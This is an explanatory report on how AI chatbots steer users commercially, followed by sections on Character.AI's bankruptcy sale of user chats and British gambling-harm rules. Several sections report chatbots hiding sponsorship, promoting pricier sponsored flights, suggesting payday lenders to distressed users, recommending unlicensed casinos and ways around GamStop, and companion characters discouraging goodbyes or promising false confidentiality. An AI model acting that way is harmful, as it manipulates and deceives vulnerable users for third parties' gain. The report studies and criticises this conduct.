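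The prompt also described the customer as either wealthier, such as a surgeon or an executive, or poorer, such as a warehouse worker or a single parent. *Just Ask for a Table*, a replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), found that on average the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the wealthier customers and 49% of the poorer ones. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time overall. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for wealthier customers rose by about 17 points, while the rate for poorer ones fell slightly, if at all.

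Wealth wasn't the only difference between the two groups. The wealthier customers were mostly going on holiday or seeing friends, while the poorer ones had family emergencies or trouble with a landlord. To separate money from urgency, Wu and colleagues ran another version that stated the customer's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted the results to this formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ · r · c₂)

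Here *c₁* is the price of the cheaper flight, *c₂* the price of the sponsored one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A high *α* means that the model tends to recommend sponsors regardless of the prices, wealth and commission rate. *β* measures how much the extra cost to the customer matters, and *γ* measures how much the commission matters. For most models *β* was larger than *γ*. Maier and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its recommendations by a few percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made a sponsored recommendation about 80 percentage points more likely.

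The replication also reports that its *α* for GPT-3.5, 0.81, almost exactly matches the original 0.86, but these numbers seem to be in different units. The original is a probability, whereas 0.81 is a log-odds, which converts to a probability of about 69%. The replication therefore supports the general pattern better than the exact figure.

Most models followed the instruction less often when the customer was poor, but the company's potential earnings made little difference. Models still recommended the more expensive flight 21% of the time when customers could afford only the cheaper one, and 31% of the time when customers could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it to 93% of the poorer customers who could afford neither.

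Telling a chatbot to act only in the customer's interest doesn't reliably reduce its promotion of sponsors. With that instruction, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

### Interrupting a booking

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway. When it did, they checked whether it praised that flight above the customer's choice, left out the price, or failed to mention the sponsorship.

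The models didn't lie about either flight. Most of the newer models also gave the price, although GPT-3.5 left it out 92% of the time. On average, the models failed to disclose sponsorship in 65% of cases. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never praised the sponsored flight above the customer's choice, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

The figures for hidden sponsorship are shaky because another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave one set of replies to several judges, GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% of them and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, found it in 5%. The judges agreed much more closely on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight.

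### A payday lender for someone who can't pay the rent

The third experiment used a general assistant instead of a booking site. Its system prompt included an instruction to promote two American payday lenders, Advance America and SpeedyCash, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Payday lenders make small, short-term loans at very high cost. Depending on the message, the user was a few hundred dollars short of the rent, needed a car repair or a school laptop, couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, or had just gambled away their life savings. The user ended each message by asking what to do.

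Wu and colleagues ran this test on ten models. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a payday lender in 0% of replies without reasoning and 1% with it. The other nine did so at least 60% of the time. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models to solve maths problems, with a similar prompt telling them to promote paid study services.

| Model | Brought up the sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
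|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56–69% | 100% | 25% | 0–1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93–94% | 81–84% | 0% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79–88% | 87–93% | 0% | up to 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66–93% | 65–74% | 39% | 60% or more |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 35–38% | 47% | 60% or more |

The ranges in the two flight columns span the results for poorer and wealthier customers, for models that reasoned before answering. Claude's figures for bringing up the sponsored flight are uncertain because the text of the paper gives 28% and 50% instead. The table omits four models from the payday test: Qwen 3 Next (which reached 100%), DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also omits Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older version of a model already listed.

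A model could leave out a payday loan that would harm the user and still follow the prompt. Wu and colleagues say that models identify both lenders as predatory without searching the web, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. Claude promoted the study service in a quarter of its replies, so it wasn't simply ignoring sponsors. GPT-5.1, by contrast, never promoted the study service to someone whose problem it could solve itself, but it often suggested a payday lender to someone who needed money. Its replies may have depended on whether the user needed the product rather than on whether the product would hurt them.

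Most models were less likely to promote sponsored flights to users who seemed poor. Being short of money doesn't discourage them from suggesting payday loans in the same way, because it is the reason for the suggestion. An advertising auction has the same problem when a user's debts make a loan ad more relevant.

These rates count a reply that opens with SpeedyCash the same as one that lists it last, after suggesting a call to the landlord and a local charity. An expensive loan may be better than nothing for someone who needs insulin tonight, but it is hard to defend suggesting one to someone who has just gambled away their savings.

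### What the replication counted

Maier and colleagues repeated the payday test in May 2026 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open models, 100 times each. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini had the lowest rate, at 79%.

Maier and colleagues scored the replies by searching for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan" and "title loan", so a reply that told the user to avoid payday loans at all costs would count as promoting them. They say they read 30 random replies and estimated that this error occurred in less than 2% of replies. Thirty replies are too few to show that, because even if none of them contained the error, the true rate could be almost 10%. The error is also likely to be more common in this test than in the maths one, because good advice to someone who is broke often includes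 a warning about payday loans, while few maths answers warn against a study service.

It is safe to conclude that nearly every reply mentioned payday lending, but it is unclear how many recommended it. A keyword search also can't support the claim that there was "not a single refusal." Maier and colleagues have published all 1,200 replies, so someone could settle the matter by reading them.

### Asking for a table

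The same researchers found a simple defence for people buying flights, which was to add a request to the customer's message asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, the request worked better than a system prompt telling it to serve only the customer, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

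They did not try the request in the payday test, but they argue, plausibly, that it wouldn't protect that user. The flight customer is choosing between two similar products with visible prices, so a table makes the right choice obvious. The person who is short of rent has asked an open question, and the best answer may not be a loan. A table of lenders would help them find the cheapest one, but they wouldn't learn from it that the landlord might accept payment next week. They would also have to suspect the chatbot of favouring a sponsor when they are mostly worried about eviction.

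Still, asking for every option, including free ones, might help and would be easy to test. Companies can also refuse payday lenders as sponsors, and governments can regulate the loans, as Britain does. Maier and colleagues therefore go too far when they call safety training the only control left.

### How far a chatbot can steer shoppers

The payday-lender tests measured models' responses but not how people behave. The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

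| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would give 20%. A chatbot that only put sponsored books first did little better than the search page, so the increase came from the instruction to persuade. This supports keeping ads separate from answers, as OpenAI says it does. A company that actually does so should get results much closer to the second row than to the third.

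The models wrote roughly 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and they often raised doubts about the alternatives. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had raised such doubts. Salvi and colleagues didn't control which tactics the models used, so it isn't certain that these doubts changed people's minds.

It's also unclear how much harm the steering did. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a later paper on shopping assistants, notes that it did not significantly reduce the share of people who kept their book when offered a dollar instead. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as good as the rest. Most people who had kept their book stuck with it even after learning about the sponsorship. A bad loan can cost a borrower far more than the wrong novel. But the experiment included no financial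 products and no one in financial distress, so we can't assume that a chatbot would sell payday loans as easily as novels.

### Do labels and warnings protect people?

The labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough margin of error runs from no effect to a fall of about 12 points, or a third of the chatbot's advantage over search, so the labels could still have a modest benefit. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so other differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.

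People often miss labels. In *GenAI Advertising*, an earlier experiment with 179 people, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) placed personalised ads inside a chatbot's answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, about half of the participants noticed no ads. Once the researchers told them about the ads, they found the practice manipulative. Labels can also change where people want ads. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that labelling an ad made people more likely to prefer it at the end of an answer, where ChatGPT puts its ads.

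Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do seems to reduce its influence more than labelling its content as AI-generated. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference, as nearly everyone already knew. When participants saw the chatbot's actual instructions before the conversation, including the one to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

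A warning about a chatbot's behaviour doesn't always help, though. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they felt just as understood and cared for, were just as sure they were right, and were no more willing to make amends.

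The two results may differ because a quoted instruction is more specific than a general warning, or because people can discount an argument about policy more easily than reassurance about their own behaviour. If the second explanation is right, disclosure will protect distressed users least. A direct test would take the person who is short of rent and show them the instruction telling the chatbot to promote SpeedyCash. Neither study tried anything like this with a commercial product.

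### Illegal casinos without a sponsor

A chatbot can also send vulnerable people to harmful businesses when nobody has paid for or requested the promotion. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, March 2026), published with the Guardian and other newspapers, reported a test of seven chatbots in ten European countries. Reporters asked for casinos with the biggest bonuses, or ones that don't check a player's age. Three quarters of the replies recommended sites without the required licences.

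The most serious failure involved GamStop, a British scheme that lets people block themselves from every licensed gambling site. All seven chatbots answered a request for the ten best casinos "not on Gamstop". Few people who haven't signed up to GamStop need such a list, so the request is strong evidence that the user has a gambling problem. Meta AI said that GamStop's restrictions "can be a real pain", according to *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's findings by the campaign group CARE. Only two of the five chatbots in the Guardian's British test told users where to get help.

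Peigné and Portocarrero don't report that any casino paid the AI companies. They quote Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal and blames training data. He says illegal casinos fill the internet with promotional pages, and models learn to write like them. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why chatbots from competing companies made the same mistake. If he is right, the companies did harm through neglect, and a ban on gambling ads, such as OpenAI's, would not have prevented it because it doesn't cover a chatbot's own answers.

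Some replies included warnings, so the three-quarters figure, like the payday rates, covers both enthusiastic and reluctant replies. In Greece, ChatGPT praised ten casinos that were all on the regulator's blacklist, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate anything illicit and had offered facts and lawful alternatives. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos, which suggests that the other companies could have prevented many of these answers.

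The problem persisted into the autumn. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that every assistant in a Dutch test named at least one casino without a Dutch licence, and that three listed such casinos as legal. The organisation behind a quality mark for gambling affiliates, which earn money by referring players to casinos, ran the test and may see chatbots as competition. But university researchers found a similar failure in the United States. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that all the leading chatbots gave direct links to markets for betting on elections, which is a crime in Texas.

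## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of users' conversations

A company that hopes to stay in business has some reason to look after the people who confide in it. Character Technologies, the Californian maker of the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It has since put its platform up for sale, along with the accounts and chat histories of about 21 million American users.

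### How Character.AI made money

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Users create characters, give them personalities, and publish them for other people to talk to. Many users treated the characters as friends or partners, and some characters posed as therapists or doctors. When De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps, Character.AI's characters tried to keep users from leaving after about a quarter of goodbyes.

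In 2025 most of Character.AI's revenue came from a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Revenue was running at about $30 million a year, and the company hoped to reach $50 million by December. If all the revenue came from subscriptions at full price, about 250,000 of its 20 million monthly users were paying, or one in 80.

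Users who didn't subscribe could be expensive. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that computing costs rise with every conversation. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* cites company legal filings that put average use at about two hours a day. If an hour of chat cost only 1 cent to run (an invented figure), a subscriber who chatted for two hours every day would pay $120 a year and cost $7, leaving enough to cover about 15 free users with the same habits. Character.AI had roughly 79 free users for each subscriber, so at that rate they would have had to average less than 25 minutes a day for the company to cover even its computing costs.

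### What the company told the court

Character.AI said in a court application that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had contributed to its "inability to generate sufficient cash flows", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). KQED reports that chief executive Colin Adams said in a sworn declaration that potential investors were worried about litigation and that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

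Several families had sued Character.AI over harm to their children. In the first widely reported case, in 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued after he formed an intense attachment to one of the company's characters and died by suicide. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled multiple such lawsuits in 2026. The company did not disclose the amount, and a settlement doesn't establish what a court would have found.

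*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's own filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company had tried to save money by making the product cheaper to run, but this did not work.

### Why devoted users did not make it profitable

Character.AI could not make a profit even though users spent two hours a day on it. Because it charged a flat subscription and had a large free tier, those hours mostly added to its costs. Users' attachment may even have increased the losses, if those who talked most were also the ones whose families sued.

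The company probably also lost users by protecting teenagers. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By October 2026 it had about 12 million monthly users, 40% fewer than in early 2025. It is unclear how much of that fall came from the ban, because the cheaper product may also have led users to leave.

Despite the bankruptcy, the people behind Character.AI may still have gained from its users' devotion. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million. A year later Google hired its founders and licensed its technology, which McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, describes as an unusual way to acquire a company. Harrison Dupré puts that deal at $2.7 billion, or about 90 times the revenue the company was making in 2025. Google was paying for researchers and technology more than for customers,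 but millions of enthusiastic users had helped make Character.AI attractive.

The failure is also weak evidence about apps that charge differently. A competitor that charges for each message, or strictly limits free use, would earn more from the same two hours. One company's accounts are far too little evidence for Koebler's headline, which extends the lesson to the economics of AI as a whole.

### What was for sale

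Character.AI has records of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. The total exceeds the number of monthly users because it includes people who no longer use the app. The count of minors is probably too low because it leaves out children who gave a false age.

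Each chat is linked to the user's profile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarizes the same press release. The records also include IP addresses, location-related metadata and the company's risk scores for users it flagged. Some conversations are sexually explicit, and in others people, including children, discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with characters that claimed to be therapists.

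Some characters had promised confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested a "therapist" on the app, it told them that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me". A distressed 15-year-old is much more likely to have read a message like this than the company's privacy policy, which is a separate document.

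### A buyer one day old

Under Chapter 11 of U.S. bankruptcy law, a company can keep operating under court supervision while it sells its assets. It usually picks a first bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price. Character.AI had two such bidders. One of them, Disney, offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology, in a deal that excludes users' data and chats.

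On 14 November, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the proposed buyer of the app itself, one day after the firm was registered in Delaware. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the firm offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. It would collect a $350,000 fee if the company sold to someone else. The proposed agreement did not require the firm to keep the existing privacy protections, and did not restrict how it could use the data or pass it on.

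Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the identity of the firm's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

### The fight over the privacy policy

Federal bankruptcy law gives customers some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids it to share personal information with outsiders, it can sell that information only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed. To approve a sale, the court must find that nobody has shown it would break other laws. The parties therefore disagreed about what Character.AI's policy had promised and whether state law allowed a sale.

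On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman to advise on what the company could sell and on what terms. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia supported the request, according to *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026). They had already asked the court to set conditions on any sale to "protect children and consumers", in the words of the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company then sent bidders a standard contract that left out all nine of the states' conditions.

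Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The attorneys general pointed out that, in the same policy, the company told users it did not sell personal information. Many companies include both statements in their policies, on the theory that transferring records to a buyer of the whole business is different from selling them as a product. Someone who has told a chatbot about an eating disorder probably cares more about who can read the conversation than about this distinction, even if lawyers find it natural.

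On 30 October, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), which cites the legal news service MLex. On 4 November he approved the auction rules, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). By 2 December the court had appointed an ombudsman, Harrison Dupré reports.

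In late November, a bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They argued that state law bars the company from selling chats that contain sensitive information or that users wrote as minors. Oregon's attorney general added that a buyer would have no duty to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

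Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it determined whether the company had the right to collect the data and train models on it. He accepts that the court would want to sell before the assets lose value. A long pause could leave less for creditors and might force the app to close, which would also hurt users who are attached to its characters. But a court can't easily retrieve conversations once a buyer has copied them, so a mistaken sale is harder to correct than an unnecessary delay.

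### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash. Immersive Holdings will get the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The states are still objecting. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

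The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running and needs the records so that people can still open their accounts and old chats. The price is compatible with this, since it is close to the company's annualised revenue in 2025. Even if the brand, apps and models were worth nothing, the buyer would be paying less than $2 for each adult's account in the United States. But a new owner could still find other uses for the records later.

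The company also says that the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18 users or their associated data. This is a real concession to the states, but the company probably gave up little, because those users can no longer have open-ended chats and their records carry the greatest legal risk. The exclusion would presumably not cover children who registered as adults. It also might not cover someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 18, unless the company also removes chats that users wrote before turning 18, as the states' argument would require.

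### Safety records in a new owner's hands

A solvent company that sold its users' confessions would expect to lose customers and investors. Once it is bankrupt, its managers have to raise money for creditors, and its reputation matters mainly if it affects the sale price. Character.AI's conduct in November fits this pattern. It proposed a contract with no privacy limits and tried to hide who was backing the buyer. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told Bloomberg Law that bankruptcy is a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

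The states, the US Trustee and the judge forced the company to name the backer and probably to leave minors' accounts out of the sale. Reputation also remains some incentive, because a buyer who plans to run the app needs users to stay, but that incentive now depends on the buyer's plans. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain high safety and privacy standards, but the firm is a month old and has no record to judge. If the app keeps losing money, its owner could face the same choice that Character.AI did.

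The risk scores make this more troubling. A company can use them to direct users who may be in danger to a helpline or to watch their conversations more closely, but a later owner could use them to find customers who are lonely or desperate enough to keep paying. There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs intends to do this, and a responsible owner would also want the scores, to better identify which of its new users need help.

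Deleting the scores before the sale would also give people only limited protection, because anyone who holds the chat histories can use a language model to produce new ones. Any limit on reusing safety data would therefore have to cover the conversations too. Character.AI could have avoided much of the problem by routinely deleting old chats while it was still solvent. But many users want to keep their chats, and the states investigating the company may need them as evidence.

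## Online gambling in Britain: spotting harm and checking finances

Online gambling companies in Britain have to search their records for customers who may be coming to harm, and act on what they find even when those customers are profitable. The Gambling Commission, which licenses the companies, can fine them or take away their licences if they fail. The duty is demanding because they earn most of their money from a small share of their customers. It is a useful precedent for AI companies, which also hold detailed records of what people do.

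### Where the money comes from

Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analysed records from 139,152 British accounts at seven large companies for the year to June 2019. They ranked customers by how much they staked. Ranking them by losses would have been confusing, because about 10% of customers won money over the year, so the biggest losers provided more than 100% of revenue.

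| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of the companies' revenue |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% |

The paper's averages imply that the companies earned about £275 a year per account. An account in the top 1% brought in about £10,000, and one in the bottom half less than £3. Losing one customer from the top 1% therefore cost a company as much as losing more than 3,000 from the bottom half. Revenue is less concentrated in other industries. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers provided 67% of sales.

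More recent data show a similar pattern. *New Study* (Rose, 2026) reports that the top 20% of American online casino players bet 95% of the money. The British figure for casino games, slots and bingo was 97%.

Not all heavy gamblers are harmed by gambling. Australian researchers cited by Forrest and McHale found that only 7% to 12% of people who gambled above a suggested safe limit experienced harm. The systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a Finnish survey in which problem gamblers were 2.8% of gamblers but accounted for 18.8% of spending. Among the heaviest spenders, who accounted for half of all spending, 29% were problem gamblers. These survey figures are rough because people remember their gambling poorly. When researchers asked customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost over the past 30 days, only 4% gave an answer within 10% of the true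 figure.

A company that protects harmed customers will therefore lose a good deal of revenue, but not most of it. However, it can't easily tell which customers are being harmed, and it has a financial reason to assume that heavy gamblers are happy.

VIP schemes reward a gambling company's heaviest customers with bonuses, free bets, gifts or a personal account manager, so they encourage the frequent, high-stakes play that can be a sign of harm. Some bookmakers depend on very few such customers. According to Gambling Harm's *Betr Sportsbook used just 20 VIP gamblers for over half of revenue*, the Australian bookmaker PointsBet told the stock exchange that its rival Betr had made more than half of its January 2025 winnings from 20 people. This is a competitor's claim about one month, and Betr declined to comment on it.

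### The duty to identify, act and evaluate

The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rule, a condition of nearly every online gambling licence, requires companies to identify customers who may be coming to harm, act to reduce that harm, and evaluate whether the action worked. These duties start when a customer opens an account, so a company can't wait months for a pattern to emerge.

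Companies must watch for seven kinds of signs that gambling may be harming a customer. The examples come from the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022, last revised in 2023).

| What companies must watch | Possible warning signs |
|---|---|
| Amount spent | Spending far more than other customers |
| Pattern of spending | Binges, or large deposits on payday |
| Time | Longer sessions, or gambling overnight |
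| Behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic betting |
| What customers tell staff | Anger, or requests for bonuses after losing |
| Use of protective tools | Repeated changes to deposit limits, past self-exclusion |
| Account details | Failed deposits, several payment methods |

Companies must also consider what makes a person vulnerable. The guidance lists much the same risks as the financial regulator's, such as illness and bereavement, and singles out customers under 25. Companies don't have to screen everyone for all of these, but they should act on what they already know. In one of the guidance's examples of bad practice, a company kept offering bonuses to a customer who had told it that they were recently bereaved and struggling with their gambling.

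A company must match its response to how serious the signs of harm are. It might begin with a pop-up about the customer's spending, then telephone, then require the customer to choose a spending limit. If that fails, it can impose a limit or a break, and finally close the account. In a serious case it should skip the early steps. Once a customer shows "strong indicators of harm", the company must stop sending them direct marketing and prevent them from taking up new bonuses. It must also have automated systems that act quickly in such cases, and customers can contest an automated decision.

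Each company decides what counts as a strong indicator, so it could set the bar so high that it hardly ever had to stop marketing to anyone. The Commission partly guards against this by requiring each company to intervene every year with a share of its customers at least as large as the known rate of problem gambling for the products it sells. But pop-ups and emails count as interventions, so a company could meet this minimum without changing how anyone gambles.

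Customers generally can't enforce these rules. Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka (2025) point out in *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* that the High Court has ruled that gambling companies don't owe their customers a duty of care, whatever the licence conditions suggest. Customers can use data protection law instead, as one problem gambler did against Sky Betting over targeted marketing.

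### Deposit limits and self-exclusion

Customers can also protect themselves by limiting how much they deposit, taking a break of a few days or weeks, or excluding themselves for longer. They can exclude themselves from a single company or, through GamStop, from all licensed gambling sites in Britain. GamStop is the scheme whose restrictions several chatbots helped people avoid.

Some evidence supports these tools. *Applying the Canadian Low-Risk Gambling Guidelines to Gambling Harm Reduction in England* describes the research on reducing gambling harm as mixed, but finds limits on frequency and spending among the more promising methods. In Canada, problem gamblers who set themselves limits and kept to them experienced less harm. People who keep to a limit may have had more self-control to begin with, so the limits may not explain all of the difference.

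The main drawback of these tools is that customers have to choose to use them, and only a small minority of people with gambling problems ever exclude themselves. Customers can also set a meaninglessly high limit, such as £50,000, so the Commission treats such limits as a marker of harm.

Limits set by the company avoid this problem only if the company applies them. QuinnBet had deposit limits for customers aged 18 to 24, but relied on a manual process that let some of them spend more than the limit. It agreed to pay £609,104 for this and other failings, including weak controls on money laundering, according to Gaming Intelligence's *Investigation found failings in the online gambling operator’s AML/CTF*.

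### Two checks on customers' finances

Records of someone's gambling don't show whether they can pay their rent. The Commission has therefore developed two financial checks, which people often confuse.

The first, the financial vulnerability check, searches only public records for bankruptcy, court judgments over unpaid debts, and formal arrangements with creditors. From 30 August 2024, the Gambling Commission's *Financial vulnerability check* rule required companies to check anyone whose deposits exceeded their withdrawals by more than £500 in 30 days. The threshold fell to £150 on 28 February 2025.

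The second, the financial risk assessment, is for much heavier spending and hasn't started yet. Credit reference agencies, which hold the data that lenders use, will give the gambling company an overall assessment and tell it whether the customer has defaulted on a debt, has several debts in arrears, has significant arrears, or is on a debt management plan.

| Check | Net deposits that trigger it, age 25 and over | Under 25 |
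|---|---|---|
| Financial vulnerability check | £150 in 30 days | £150 in 30 days |
| Financial risk assessment, first stage | £5,000 in 24 hours | £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Financial risk assessment, final stage | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

Neither assesses whether a customer can afford their gambling, although newspapers and gamblers often call them affordability checks. In *Financial risk assessments pilot*, Rhodes (2026), the Commission's director of major policy projects, says the new assessment will not consider income and that the Commission has no plans for a check that does.

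### What the pilot tested

Companies and credit agencies tested the risk assessments on past customer data. The second stage of the pilot covered 860,000 accounts and about 1.7 million checks, according to InterGame's *Gambling Commission claims more financial risk check success*.

The pilot suggested that fewer than 3% of active accounts would need an assessment at the final thresholds. In 97% of those cases, the company could get the result without asking the customer for anything, compared with the 80% the government had expected. About one account in 1,000 would need an assessment that the company couldn't get this way, sometimes because it had never properly verified the customer's name or address.

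High spenders were two to four times as likely as comparable people to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year. These figures show that the assessments would cover a group in which financial trouble is common, but not that gambling caused the debts.

No company took action on the basis of an assessment during the pilot, so it couldn't show whether the assessments help anyone. Rhodes calls the results very encouraging, and they are as far as convenience is concerned.

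In July 2026 the Commission decided to introduce financial risk assessments in stages, beginning with the largest companies. Rhodes (2026) says in *Financial risk assessments update* that fewer than 0.5% of customers ever deposit enough to reach the first-stage threshold. In the early stages, the Commission won't punish companies for failing to act on an assessment if they meet their existing duties. It has not yet set a start date. In November, Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* that the Commission had named the groups working on the details and would confirm the timetable at the end of the year.

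The industry's trade body and the Commission developed a voluntary code to fill the gap (SBC News, *Legal Eye Summer 2024*, 2024). The code sets out what member companies should do when a customer wants to deposit more than £5,000 net in a month.

### One customer and both checks

Suppose Daniel, who is 31 and takes home £2,000 a month, starts gambling online after his father dies. In the first month he deposits £200 and withdraws £20. His net deposits of £180 trigger a financial vulnerability check. Daniel is behind on two credit cards, but neither lender has taken him to court, so the check finds no sign of debt problems in the public records.

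The licence rule doesn't require the company to repeat the check for 12 months, although *Financial vulnerability checks* (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026), a post on the Commission's own website, gives the period as six months. If a lender wins a court judgment against Daniel in the meantime, the company may not find out.

By the summer he is losing £900 a month, or £2,700 in 90 days, which is too little to trigger a risk assessment even at the final thresholds. When his losses reach £1,100 a month, he passes the £3,000 threshold and the credit agency reports his arrears. The company must then consider this alongside everything else it knows about him. It might stop his marketing emails and set a deposit limit.

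However, none of this would happen under the first-stage thresholds, because Daniel never deposits £5,000 in a day. He could lose more than half his income every month without any company having to look at his credit record. He would also avoid an assessment at the final stage if he split his gambling equally between two companies, since each counts only the deposits made with it.

The checks would miss other people. A widow gambling away £40,000 of savings may pay every bill on time until the money is gone, so neither check would show a problem. For her, and for Daniel in the early months, protection depends on whether the company notices the other markers of harm, such as gambling at three in the morning or telling staff about a death in the family.

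### Betfred and Unibet

On 30 June 2026 the Gambling Commission announced that Petfre (Gibraltar), which runs Betfred's online business, would pay £900,000 for social responsibility failures (*Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited to pay £900,000 for regulatory failures*, 2026). In its fuller account of the case, the Commission lists breaches of five paragraphs of the licence rule, including those on flagging harm promptly and using automated systems to act on it.

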